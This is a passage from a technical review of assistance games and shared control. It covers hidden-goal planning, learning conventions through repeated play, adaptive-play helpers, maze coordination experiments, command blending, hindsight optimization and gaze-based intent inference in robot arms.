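Designers can simplify the problem by assuming a particular human policy and computing only the assistant's best response. They could then hold the assistant's policy fixed, improve the human's, and keep alternating. Nayyar and colleagues point out that this process can stop at an equilibrium that is not the best pair, such as the one in the kitchen where the assistant always adds eggs.

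In the hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues, the human chooses actions at random, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state and the goal. The assistant therefore faces one of several MDPs, one for each goal, without knowing which. They proved that solving the model is PSPACE-complete, although it looks much simpler than a general POMDP because the goal never changes. This holds even when every action has only one possible outcome, because the human's random choices can stand in for the randomness of the world.

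The proof uses a logical formula with several clauses. The human sets some of the variables at random, the assistant sets the others in response, and the hidden goal is to make one particular clause true. The assistant can be sure of succeeding only if it can make every clause true, whatever the human does. The human's actions in this game reveal nothing about the goal, unlike in most situations where people want help.

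Fern and colleagues therefore studied a narrower model in which an offer of help never does harm. Before each human action, the assistant offers help with one possible action, such as opening a door or suggesting a shortcut to a folder. If the action suits the human's goal, the human takes it and both earn a reward of 1. Otherwise the human carries on as before. Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete in general, but there is a simple rule with a guarantee. Under this rule, the assistant offers the action that suits the most probable set of goals, counting only goals that fit everything the human has done so far.

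Every refusal at least halves the total probability of the remaining goals. If the offered action suited goals with at least half of that probability, the refusal rules those goals out. If it suited less than half, so did the action the human took instead, because the assistant always offers the action that suits the most probability. The human's action then rules out the goals it doesn't suit, which hold more than half. The average number of refusals therefore cannot exceed the entropy of the goals, a measure of uncertainty that is at most the base-2 logarithm of their number. For 1,024 equally likely folders, the limit is an average of 10 refusals. Fern and colleagues also constructed cases in which every assistant averages at least half the logarithm, so no other rule could do much better in general. If the human has only one acceptable action for each state and goal, the simple rule is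 optimal.

For the wider hidden-goal model, Fern and colleagues update the assistant's belief after each human action and then choose the help that looks best in the short term. Searching a few steps ahead improved results slightly in their tests but took much more computation. Choosing short-term help works because people pursuing a goal usually reveal it anyway, so the assistant rarely needs to act just to gain information. Where the assistant can ask questions, Fern and colleagues expect a small amount of looking ahead to be enough.

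### Learning first or helping at once

According to *AssistanceZero*, Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding a best response to a fixed human policy amounts to solving a POMDP. Their paper, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, compared this approach with reward learning, in which a system first learns a reward function from human feedback and then acts to maximize it. *AssistanceZero* trains a neural network to respond to a fixed model of the human.

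In one example, a robot has to bake a pie while the person who knows which filling to use is busy. A system that must finish learning before it acts can only wait or guess, but an assistant can start on the dough, which every pie needs, and ask about the filling when the person is free. It can do this because its plan accounts for what it expects to learn later.

In the paperclips game, the human demonstrates first and the assistant then works alone, so learning is separate from acting. The assistant receives no more evidence after the demonstration, so it gains nothing from keeping its options open. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it should then maximize the average reward function under its belief, which means solving an ordinary MDP. Reward learning therefore gives up little when people can provide all their feedback in advance. When feedback arrives during the task, an assistant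 can do better than reward learning, but it has to solve the harder planning problem.

### Does the human need to track the assistant's belief?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief, and the human's depends only on those and the goal. *AssistanceZero* cites their paper for the stronger claim that some optimal human policy depends only on the state and the goal. That claim is false in general, as a small variation on the button game shows.

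Suppose the human is equally likely to want tea or coffee. On half of all mornings, a note on the counter names the drink. Both players see the note if there is one, and then it is thrown away. The human can now press a stiff button, which lowers the reward by 0.2, or do nothing. The assistant then brings a drink, and the right one earns 1. With the assistant's best response to each policy, the average rewards are:

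| Human's policy | With a note | Without a note | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press for tea, but only if there was no note | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Always press for tea | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Never press | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The counter is empty on both kinds of morning when the human has to decide, so a human who looks only at the state and the goal cannot tell whether the assistant already knows the drink. That human can earn at most 0.9, while one who also considers the assistant's belief earns 0.95. Adding a clock to the state would not help, because the decision comes at the same time every morning.

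This is consistent with the general theorem of Nayyar and colleagues, under which each player in an optimal solution may need to use both their private information and the belief that follows from what everyone has seen. For the human, these are the goal and the assistant's belief about the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac likewise write the human's optimal policy as a function of the state, the belief and the goal.

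The human's policy needs to depend only on the state and the goal if the state preserves everything that shaped the assistant's belief, as it would if the note stayed on the counter. The state and the goal are also enough for a human who ignores what the assistant knows. *AssistanceZero* uses such a human as a simplification, while acknowledging that a policy could depend on the whole history. Its method of finding a best response works even if an optimal human would need that history. But the resulting pair of policies may not be optimal, because this human cannot stop signalling once the assistant has understood unless something in the world has visibly changed.

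## Can the two learn to coordinate by playing repeatedly?

Computing a pair of policies in advance requires knowing the whole game and choosing among equally good conventions. A person who uses the same assistant every day may not need policies computed in advance, because the two can try things and keep what works. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues worked out how well and how quickly the two can learn to coordinate when each learns separately.

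Their game has T rounds, each with three steps:

1. The human sees a goal, which may differ from the last one, and acts.
2. The assistant sees the action but not the goal, and responds.
3. Both receive a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on the goal and both actions.

The goals may follow any pattern, but they don't depend on what happens during play. After each round, the assistant learns only what its own response earned. If it brought tea and earned 0, it cannot tell whether coffee or juice would have been right. The human knows the goal and can work out what every other pair of actions would have earned.

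### Assistance regret

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the players earned).

The best pair is the one that would have earned the most over the whole sequence of goals. In the game with two buttons for tea and coffee, a perfect convention earns 100 in 100 rounds, so players who earned 80 have a regret of 20 if α is 1. A smaller α sets a lower standard. The players are learning successfully if their regret grows more slowly than T, because the average shortfall per round then shrinks towards zero.

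Learning theory usually measures each player's regret separately, as how much that player would have gained from a different fixed policy while the other player's policies stayed the same. If the human wants each drink half the time, a pair stuck in the uninformative equilibrium (always left, always tea) has no regret by this measure. Its assistance regret is half a point per round, because assistance regret also considers changing both players' policies together.

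### Why the guarantee stops at 63%

With 10 human actions, 10 responses and 20 goals, there are 10³⁰ pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify the search by choosing only the assistant's policy, which is a list with one response for each human action. The human can pick the entry that suits the goal best, so a list's value for a given goal is the reward of its best entry.

Suppose there are two buttons, and the human wants tea, coffee or juice equally often. The assistant can bring a tray with a small cup of each, a kettle with tea bags and instant coffee, or a glass of juice. The buttons themselves do not affect the reward.

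| Responses on the list | Tea | Coffee | Juice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tray | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| kettle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| juice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| tray and kettle | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| tray and juice | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.80 |
| kettle and juice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Juice is worth 0.33 alone and adds just as much to the kettle, but it adds only 0.10 to the tray, which already includes some juice. An entry never adds more to a list than it would to a shorter version of that list. A function with these diminishing returns is called submodular.

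Someone who filled the buttons one at a time, always adding the most useful response, would choose the tray and then the kettle. That list earns 0.90, while the best one earns 1. When the human's actions are pure signals, this rule always reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best value, or about 63%. If there are k buttons, adding all k entries of the best list would close the whole gap between the current value and the best value. Because returns diminish, at least one of those entries closes at least 1/k of the gap, so the rule's choice does too. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original, which is 25% for two buttons, 35% for ten, and never more than 1/e, or about 37%.

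Ananthakrishnan and colleagues need a more general method, because the human's actions may also affect the reward and the players don't know which goals are coming. Their method first allows fractional lists, such as half a kettle and half a juice on the same button, which turns the choice into a smooth problem that standard learning algorithms can solve quickly. It then treats the fractions as probabilities and draws an actual list at random. The 63% comes from this last step. If each of ten buttons holds a tenth of a kettle, the fractions count as one whole kettle in the smooth problem, but ten independent draws produce at least one kettle only 65% of the time. With more buttons, the figure falls towards 63%.

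An efficient method with a better guarantee is unlikely to exist. Finding the best list can amount to the maximum coverage problem, as in the one-round game with ten signals. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard even to distinguish cases where some k responses satisfy every goal from cases where no k responses satisfy even slightly more than 63% of them. A learning algorithm with a better guarantee could distinguish these cases, because we could run it on randomly drawn goals for long enough and check whether any of its policy pairs did better than 63%.

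Ananthakrishnan and colleagues conclude that for any α above 1 − 1/e, no algorithm that runs in polynomial time per round can guarantee that the average shortfall shrinks to zero at a polynomial rate, unless RP = NP. RP = NP would mean that every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm, which few researchers believe.

This limit applies to algorithms that must work for every game. The tea and coffee game is small enough to check all 16 pairs of policies and find a perfect one. A guarantee of 63% also adds little there, since an assistant that ignores the buttons and guesses already scores 50%.

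### A steady human and an adaptable assistant

Two players who both adapt can keep failing to coordinate, for example when both switch conventions at once. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this by giving the players different roles.

The human plans as if controlling both players, using the goals seen so far, but carries out only the human's half of the plan. The plan never depends on what the assistant has done. The assistant keeps a separate record for each human action and learns from the rewards which response works best after it. In the tea and coffee game, the human might set the convention of pressing left for tea, and the assistant would learn it by finding through trial and error that tea earns a reward after a left press.

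The human's plan changes as new goals arrive, and each change makes some of what the assistant has learned out of date. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, apart from a small term, the assistance regret is at most

(regret of the human's plans) + (tracking regret of the assistant).

Tracking regret is the assistant's shortfall against a policy that may change a certain number of times. The human should therefore change plans rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly when the human does change plans. The human's algorithm draws its random numbers once and reuses them in every round, because new draws could turn the same fractional list into a different actual list each time and cause many needless changes. For a given number of actions, the algorithm changes plans about √T times over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. The assistant can use any algorithm with the best possible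 tracking regret, such as Fixed-Share (1998), which keeps the weight of every response high enough to recover.

An assistant that has to follow S changes over T rounds loses about √(T × S) in total. If S is about √T, the total loss is about T^(3/4). The average loss per round then falls in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

The players can learn faster if they agree on a code beforehand. They first draw a random string of human actions as an alert. Whenever the human's plan changes, the human plays this string and then uses the code to spell out the assistant's new policy. With ten human actions, ten responses and a million rounds, the alert takes 12 actions and the policy another 10, so the players lose at most 22 rounds of reward each time the plan changes. The chance that the alert ever appears by accident is at most one in a million.

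With the code, regret grows roughly as √T, so playing 100 times as many rounds makes the average shortfall per round ten times smaller. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. It is not yet known whether players can achieve this rate without a code.

These rates describe the long run. With ten actions for each player and no code, the bound on regret after T rounds is 100 × T^(3/4), multiplied by a constant and a logarithmic factor. Even ignoring those two factors, the bound exceeds the total possible reward until the pair has played 100 million rounds. A real pair might learn much faster, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

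### When goals react to play

The guarantee fails if the goals can depend on what the players have done. Suppose there are two buttons and three drinks, and only the right drink earns a reward. An adversary who knows how the players tend to act chooses which drink the human wants next. To supply a given drink more than half the time, the assistant must bring it more than half the time after at least one of the buttons. Only one drink per button can meet this condition, so the adversary can always choose a drink that the assistant supplies at most half the time.

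At least one drink came up in at most a third of the rounds, so in hindsight a fixed pair of policies that gave up on it would have succeeded in at least two thirds of them. With α = 1, the players therefore lose at least one sixth of a point per round, however long they play. They can still meet the 63% standard in this example, because 63% of two thirds is 42%. With five drinks and four buttons, the same argument narrowly rules out that standard too.

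People's goals often depend on earlier rounds; someone who has just had three coffees may want water. But users do not usually choose whatever the assistant is least prepared for, so a pair may still learn well in practice without the guarantee.

### Learning from actions alone

The assistant in this game sees the reward after every round, but many machines cannot. When a person wearing an exoskeleton adjusts their walking to save energy, the machine can measure their movements but not their effort. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) presents a learning method for such cases. The assistant, called the helper, sees neither the cost that the human wants to minimize nor its gradient, which shows how the cost would change if the actions changed slightly, and it does not try to infer the cost function. The goal stays the same throughout, and the actions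 are continuous quantities, such as a force or an angle.

Isa (2026) gives the update rule in a poster on the same work. Instead of choosing a single action, the assistant commits for a while to a rule for reacting to the human:

u = u₀ + νL(x − x₀).

Here x is the human's action and u is the assistant's. The previous stage ended at x₀ and u₀. The assistant draws L, a slope (or a matrix when the actions have several dimensions), at random from a list, and ν determines how strongly the assistant reacts. The human adjusts x to make the cost as low as the rule allows. The players then start the next stage from where they ended, with a newly drawn L.

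Suppose the cost is ½x² + ½u², which is lowest when both actions are 0. The assistant does not know this. The players start at x = 0.4 and u = 0.6, where the cost is 0.26. If the assistant kept u fixed, the human could reduce the cost only to 0.18. With νL = 1, the assistant's rule becomes u = x + 0.2. The human's best choice is then x = −0.1, which moves the assistant to u = 0.1 and reduces the cost to 0.01. If νL is −1 in the next stage, the rule is u = −x, and the human moves both players to the optimum by choosing x = 0.

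The rule lets the human steer the assistant's action to reduce the cost, without having to teach or signal anything. A human who optimizes perfectly cannot end a stage worse off, because staying at x₀ leaves both actions unchanged. But the slopes have to vary. If the assistant had used νL = 1 twice, the second rule would have matched the first and the players would have stayed where they were.

The method converges under three conditions. First, the cost must change smoothly. Second, it must meet the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the cost to be steeper the further it is above its minimum. This rules out flat places and false minima where the players could get stuck. Third, the slopes must line up well enough with directions in which the cost falls.

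The expected excess cost then shrinks by at least a constant factor per stage. If that factor is 0.8, about 11% of the excess remains after ten stages. When the human's adjustments are noisy, the excess stops shrinking at a noise floor. A larger ν amplifies the noise and raises this floor, but a smaller ν slows progress.

### The experiments with people

An earlier paper by the same researchers describes a simpler version in detail. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) asked 80 people recruited online to move a mouse sideways to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible. The circle's radius depended on the positions of both the mouse and the machine. The machine started from one of eight wrong estimates of the best pair of actions.

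Each of the ten iterations had two ten-second trials. In one, the machine held its action still and recorded where the person settled. In the other, the machine made its action follow the person's and recorded where its own action ended up. These two positions became its new estimate. The program also mirrored the mouse's movement at random so that people could not memorize the right place.

The machine's estimates converged quickly to the optimum and closely matched those in a simulation where the person always finds the best action. In that simulation, the error halves with every iteration after the first.

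The method also converged in three versions where the person, the machine or both controlled two dimensions, with 20 people in each. These versions took longer because each iteration needed one trial for every pairing of a human dimension with a machine dimension, plus one more. When the person and the machine each controlled two dimensions, that meant five trials. Each trial lasted 25 seconds because people found the task harder, so ten iterations took about 21 minutes. With ten dimensions each, one iteration would need 101 trials. The 2026 method tries one slope at a time, but it may need many stages to cover all the directions. Isa and colleagues also tested that method by having it help a reinforcement learning agent, instead of a person, balance a pole on a moving cart.

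The researchers say a key limitation of the 2025 study is that they gave participants the cost function. Participants could see how well they were doing at every moment, which is much easier than noticing a small change in the effort of walking.

### How far real users fit the assumptions

The two approaches make different demands:

| | Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | Isa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
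| Goal | may change every round | stays the same |
| Actions | a finite list for each player | continuous quantities |
| What the assistant sees | the human's action and the reward | both players' actions |
| What the human must do | plan for both players and change plans rarely | find a nearly optimal action under each rule |
| Long-run guarantee | at least 63% of the best fixed pair's reward | the lowest cost, apart from noise |
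| Tests with people | none | a cost shown on a screen |

Isa and colleagues' method does not need the reward, partly because the goal stays fixed. If the human responds differently to a new rule, the rule must have caused the difference. If the goal could also change, the assistant could not tell whether the rule or the goal was the cause. The method also needs actions that the players can adjust gradually, so it would not help an assistant choose between tea and coffee.

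Few people would behave like the human in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' proof, who keeps a record of every past goal, runs a complicated planning algorithm and ignores how the assistant performs. People do have steady habits, which would help the assistant learn. But someone who keeps getting coffee after pressing left for tea will probably try the other button, and the proof does not cover a human who reacts this way. The assistant also needs an accurate reward after every response, but real users rarely rate everything an assistant does.

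The assumptions of Isa and colleagues are more realistic for walking, where people are known to minimize the energy they use. Researchers can measure this energy from a person's breathing, so they could check whether the method finds the true optimum. The 2025 paper proposes comparing the method with existing ones that use these measurements to adjust an exoskeleton. Researchers would have no comparable check for goals that nobody can measure, such as a user's trust.

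Both approaches assume that the human can already tell which outcomes are better. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies assistance for someone who is still learning which of several options is best. In its simulations, assistance improved results for most learning strategies, and it worked best when the learner's first five choices revealed a lot about the best option. But an assistant that ignored that the human was still learning could do worse than no assistant.

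## How do a person and a machine steer one object together?

In the kitchen game, the cook puts out one ingredient and the helper adds another. When a human and an assistant steer a single object, such as a wheelchair or a robot arm, either can undo what the other has just done. The assistant also has to infer the goal from movements it has partly caused.

### A maze with two sets of walls

Gnomes at Night is a cooperative board game with a maze on each side of the board. Each player moves a gnome on their own side, and magnets make the two gnomes move together. The two mazes have different walls. A player cannot move through the walls on their own side but can pull their partner's gnome through the walls on the other. Chen and colleagues tested their shared-control game on a 9-by-9 grid version of Gnomes at Night in which only one player can see the treasure.

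For the player who sees the treasure, the token may be stuck in a closed room that does not exist on the partner's side. Only the partner can move it out, but the partner does not know where the treasure is or that the room exists.

In *Learning to Coordinate without Communication under Incomplete Information*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) designed an assistant for this situation. The assistant (the "helper") receives no messages during play. The human (the "seeker") may make several moves before passing control, and the helper then makes one. A seeker who needs no help would take the shortest path, so the helper treats any extra moves as a signal.

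Suppose the human moves the token right twice, then up, then back down, and passes control. The assistant maps the squares the token has visited and finds the shortest route across them from the first square to the last, which is two moves to the right. It removes those two moves and keeps the detour up and back down. If the human means this detour as a request to move down, the assistant should move down.

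The assistant recognizes such detours with four finite automata, one for each direction in which the human might want it to move. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads a sequence one item at a time, changes state after each item, and accepts or rejects the sequence depending on the state it ends in. The assistant runs every detour through all four automata and counts how often each one accepts. It then rules out the directions that its own walls block and moves in the remaining direction with the highest count.

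The assistant learns the automata with L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* relies on a teacher to say whether particular sequences belong to the pattern and whether the automaton built so far is correct. Here the teacher is the human, who answers yes or no when the assistant guesses a move. After a yes, the detours become positive examples for that move and negative examples for the other three. The human cannot check a whole automaton, so the assistant makes a limited number of further guesses instead.

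Chen and colleagues trained the assistant on 100 recorded trajectories from ten small mazes, and learning each automaton took less than 0.4 seconds. The learned automata only approximately matched the human's actual code. They compared the sequences each automaton accepted with those in the code, dividing the number in both sets by the number in either, so a perfect match would score 1. The automaton for "right" scored 0.80, the one for "left" 0.67, and those for "up" and "down" 0.58.

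In the latest version of *Learning to Coordinate without Communication under Incomplete Information* (December 2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested the assistant on ten new mazes of each size, with five treasure positions in each maze. They ran each of the resulting 50 set-ups per size 100 times. A trial failed if the token had not reached the treasure within 300 steps in a small maze or 600 in a large one.

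| Assistant | Success, 9 × 9 mazes | Success, 12 × 12 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses what the human wants | 28.62% | 17.70% |
| Interprets the detours | 90.16% | 90.54% |
| Receives each request directly | 94.08% | 98.02% |

The differences in success between the silent assistant and the one that received requests were not statistically significant. The silent pair needed more steps, however, because the human had to use some moves to signal.

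A wrong guess does lasting damage in this game. When the assistant fails to make the requested move, the human concludes that a wall on the assistant's side blocked it and plans around that wall. In the larger mazes, the human paired with the guessing assistant remembered about 40 such walls on average, and 44% of them were wrong. With the silent assistant, the human remembered about 12, of which 17% were wrong.

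The human in this experiment was a program that planned its route with a standard path-finding algorithm, signalled in a code that the researchers had fixed beforehand, and answered the assistant's questions during training. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant can quickly learn a convention that its partner already follows. A real person may have no fixed code and may make a detour by mistake, and this assistant would interpret that detour as a request.

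### Marked paths and typed messages

In *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let the players mark the squares they would like their partner to visit next. Either player can make several moves in a turn. Both can see the treasure in this version, so the assistant has to learn only about the human's walls.

For every square and direction, the assistant keeps a probability that the human can make that move, starting at one half. It updates these probabilities from the human's moves and ignores the marked paths, because a person's request may be based on a mistake. A move the human makes is strong evidence that the way is open, but not making a move is weak evidence of a wall, since the human may have had no reason to try it.

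The assistant then simulates many ways the game could continue. Each step subtracts 1 from the score, and reaching the treasure adds 100. The squares on the human's marked path add a small bonus, which rises to 1 at the last square. The bonus never exceeds the 1 point lost per step, so the assistant usually follows the marked path but leaves it for a much shorter route to the same place.

Eighteen students each played three games with this assistant, three with one that considered only the next square on the path, and three with a simple program that followed the shortest route it knew. Out of 54 games per assistant, the full-path assistant had 3 more successes than the next-square assistant (5.56 percentage points) and 10 more than the simple program (18.52 points). Its median game was 11.5 steps shorter than the next-square assistant's, but only 1.5 steps shorter than the simple program's.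 Participants found it less frustrating than the other two, although some were annoyed when it seemed to ignore the path they had marked.

Some participants also marked the squares around a closed room to show that they were trapped inside. Nobody had agreed on this signal beforehand. People invent codes in this game, and an assistant cannot count on knowing them in advance.

In the original study, Chen and colleagues let the players type messages. A language model, GPT-3.5, converted each message from the human into one of eight labels, such as "left", "reject" or "inquiry". The assistant used a request only to choose between moves it rated equally good, and it remembered any move the human had rejected as impossible.

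In an online experiment, 150 people played five rounds with another person, with this assistant, or with the same assistant without messages. People needed fewer turns with the talking assistant than with the silent one in four of the five rounds, and the overall difference was statistically significant. In the fifth round, a long wall cut off the treasure, so the players had to plan many moves together. Requests for a single move did not help with that, and pairs of people did far better than people paired with either version of the assistant. The talking assistant sent about 18 messages per round and its human partner about 9, while two people playing together sent about 7 each.

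GPT-3.5 chose the right label 74% of the time. Current language models are much stronger, but even a better model would be limited because each label can express only one move. The study also does not show how well people could signal through their moves, because the mute assistant had no way to interpret detours.

### Blending two commands

Players in the maze take turns. A person and a machine that share a robot arm usually send commands to it at the same time, so the system needs a rule for combining them. The standard rule is a weighted sum:

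final command = (1 − α) × human's command + α × assistant's command.

The human has full control when α is 0, and the assistant does when α is 1. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, a conference paper by Dragan and Srinivasa, showed that many existing methods were versions of this rule and proposed that α should depend on how confident the assistant is in its prediction of the target. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) then studied what users consider good assistance, and concluded that α should depend on the assistant's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

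The weighted sum is still a common choice, according to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025). The review covers devices controlled by people through muscle or brain signals, whose commands are often so noisy that the arm could hardly follow them unaided.

Blending can go wrong even when both commands are sensible. Suppose a vase stands in the way, and the human steers left around it while the assistant steers right. If α is one half, the sideways movements cancel and the arm hits the vase.

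The assistant can also be confident in the wrong target. Its probabilities add up to 1 over the targets on its list, so it may become almost certain that the human wants a cup when the human is reaching for a spoon that is not on the list. To guard against this, the assistant can also check whether any listed target explains the human's movements well, and return full control if none does.

### Helping before the target is known

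If an assistant waits to help until it is confident about the human's goal, the human may have done most of the work by then. Suppose a robot arm can move one unit per second. Two cups are four units ahead, one three units to the left and the other three units to the right, so each is five units away in a straight line. The human has a weak grip, so they can push the joystick only to half speed, and they begin by pushing it straight ahead.

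Moving ahead brings the arm equally close to both cups, so the assistant still gives each a probability of one half. If α is the difference between the two probabilities, it stays at zero, so the arm moves at half speed and takes eight seconds to draw level with the cups. The assistant starts to help only when the human turns towards one of them.

Hindsight optimization avoids this delay. Javdani and colleagues applied this existing planning method to shared autonomy in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015). The assistant considers every target at once and picks the action a with the lowest value of

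Σ b(θ) × C(a; θ),

where the sum runs over all targets, b(θ) is the assistant's belief in target θ, and C(a; θ) is the total cost of taking action a now and then heading for θ in the best way. This is what the assistant would do if it expected somebody to reveal the target immediately after the action.

In the example, the cost is the distance that remains after one second:

| Assistant's action | Left to go, left cup | Left to go, right cup | Average |
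|---|---|---|---|
| stay still | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| one unit towards the left cup | 4 | 4.82 | 4.41 |
| one unit straight ahead | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The assistant moves straight ahead at full speed and draws level with the cups after four seconds instead of eight. It stops there because any step towards one cup would take it away from the other. When the human turns left, the assistant's belief shifts and it continues to the left cup. If the human had leaned the joystick left at the start and raised the left cup's probability to 80%, a step directly towards that cup would have averaged 4.16, and the assistant would have veered left immediately.

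The exact solution would be a plan for a POMDP, which takes too long to compute while a person is moving a joystick. Hindsight optimization instead solves one ordinary planning problem per target. It assumes the assistant will learn the target without having to act to find out, so the assistant never asks a question or makes a small movement to see whether the human objects. This matters little if the human keeps steering, because the steering keeps providing evidence. The method also takes joystick input literally, so it does not allow for a human who exaggerates a movement to make the target clear.

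In their 2015 user study, Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimization with a method that predicted a target and then blended the commands. People finished faster with hindsight optimization and used the joystick less, but their opinions of it were mixed because some felt they had given up control in return for speed. Farhadi and colleagues also warn that systems that often override users without a clear reason frustrate them and lose their trust.

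### Inferring the target from gaze

The sooner an assistant identifies the target, the less it has to choose between waiting and risking help with the wrong object. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) adds an eye tracker, because people tend to look at an object before they reach for it. The assistant uses the joystick's direction and the point on the screen where the user's gaze rests to update its belief about which of six objects the user wants.

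The assistant then measures its uncertainty, U, as the entropy of the belief divided by the highest possible entropy. U is 1 when all six objects are equally likely and 0 when the assistant is certain. Leaving out a term for the arm's orientation, the planned movement minimizes

U × (squared distance from the position the human commands) + (1 − U) × (average squared distance from the objects, weighted by belief).

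The weight depends on confidence, as in blending, and the second term considers every possible target, as in hindsight optimization. If one object has a probability of 90% and the others 2% each, U is about 0.27 and the assistant has most of the control. If two objects have a probability of 50% each, U is still only 0.39, so the assistant has 61% of the weight without knowing which of the two the human wants, and it pulls the arm towards the midpoint between them.

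Twenty people used a game controller to pick three items out of a container in a set order. They tried this assistant and two others. One of the others weighted its help by the distance to every object. The second already knew which object was the target, but left the steering to the human until the arm was close to the target.

| | Gaze and joystick | Known target, help only nearby | Weighted by distance |
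|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 4.40 s | 11.22 s | 24.70 s |
| Length of the arm's path | 0.47 m | 0.84 m | 2.37 m |
| Total joystick input | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |
| "I felt I was in control" (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 5.80 | 3.10 |

The assistant that tracked gaze took over much more of the movement than the one that was given the target, but people felt about equally in control with both. Faster help therefore need not make people feel less in control. They felt least in control with the assistant that weighted its help by distance, which sometimes pulled the arm towards the wrong item because the objects lay close together. People may mind interference with their aims more than they mind help.

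Genua and colleagues did not test the assistant without the eye tracker, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from tracking gaze. Some of it must have come from starting to help earlier, because even the assistant that was given the target was much slower. The estimated probability that one object was the target reached 90% after 2.6 seconds on average, more than halfway through a typical pick.

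### When the two pull against each other

A wrong belief can make two players fight over the controls even though they want the same thing. Suppose a human and an assistant push a cart along a track, and its final position is the sum of their pushes. They share a penalty equal to the squared distance from the target, plus 0.1 times the square of each push. If both know the target is at +1, each pushes with a force of 0.48 and the cart stops at 0.95.

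Now suppose the assistant is certain that the target is at −1. Each player pushes harder to counter the other until the human pushes with a force of +10 and the assistant with −10, which leaves the cart at 0. The penalty is 21, nearly all of it from wasted effort. If the human let go and the assistant adjusted, the cart would end up at −0.91, with a penalty of only 3.7. But the human cannot gain by easing off a little while the assistant keeps pushing, so both keep pushing.

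The assistant could end the conflict by treating the human's resistance as evidence about the target. For this to work, it must never be completely certain of one target, because Bayes' rule cannot raise the probabilities of the others from zero.

Farhadi and colleagues describe several systems that handle such conflicts by treating the human and the robot as players with separate cost functions. These systems adjust the division of control during the task, for example when the arm nears an obstacle or the human pushes harder against the arm. In an assistance game, both players instead have the same cost function, and conflicts arise from what the assistant doesn't know.

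Sometimes the person and the assistant agree on the result but prefer different ways of getting there, and the assistant's way may be better. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, 2017) describes an assistant that estimates how willing the person is to adapt. In this model, the person remembers only the last few steps. After a disagreement, they switch to the assistant's way with some probability, called their adaptability. The assistant guides adaptable people towards its way and otherwise follows the person's.

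Suppose the human's route scores 6 points, the assistant's route scores 10, and each disagreement subtracts 1. Insisting once is worthwhile if the human has more than a one in four chance of switching, because switching gains 4 points. Now suppose half of all people are adaptable and switch 80% of the time, while the other half are stubborn and switch 5% of the time. Someone new has a 42.5% chance of switching, so the assistant should insist. If they resist, the probability that they are adaptable falls from 50% to 17%. Their chance of switching next time falls to 18%, so the assistant should then follow their route.

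The assistant in *Shared Autonomy in Web-based Human Robot Interaction* (2019) initially treats every user as fully adaptable and revises this assumption as it observes the user.

In Nikolaidis's tests with people, teams did better with the adaptive robot than with one that always followed the person's preference. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), an overview of this line of work, reports that many users switched to the robot's strategy, and they trusted the adaptive robot about as much as one that simply obeyed. A robot that always ignored the user scored highest on the task, but users trusted it less.

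The robot that ignored its users scored highest by definition, because the researchers had decided which goal was best and programmed the robot to pursue it. In an assistance game, only the human knows the goal. The assistant can still find a better route, but if it is wrong about the goal, an adaptable human may follow it to the wrong place.

### Estimating how the human reasons

The standstill with the cart is an equilibrium, which the players reach only if each correctly anticipates the other's push. People may not think that far ahead. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) let the assistant estimate how many steps of reasoning the human is using. At the lowest level, the human ignores the assistant. The assistant's first policy is the best response to that human, and the human's next policy is the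 best response to that assistant. This alternation continues up to five human levels.

During the task, the assistant checks every 0.06 seconds how the object has moved and compares this with what each of the five human policies would have produced. It gives more weight to the policies that fit better, then picks the push with the best expected outcome across all five, not just the most likely one. In this model the assistant already knows the goal, so it is uncertain only about how the human reasons.

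In a simulated balancing task, the total cost was 112, compared with 188 when the assistant used its stored reply to the most likely level and 155 when it averaged its stored replies. Most of the reduction came from the assistant's effort, which was 26, compared with 182 and 122. The human's effort was slightly higher, at 68 compared with 65 and 62. This division of effort may suit a factory worker who wants to stay in charge, but not a patient with weak arms, for whom the designer would have to give human effort more weight in the cost.

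These figures come from a single starting position, and the simulated human always used one of five policies that the assistant already knew. A real person might not follow any of them.

### When should control change hands?

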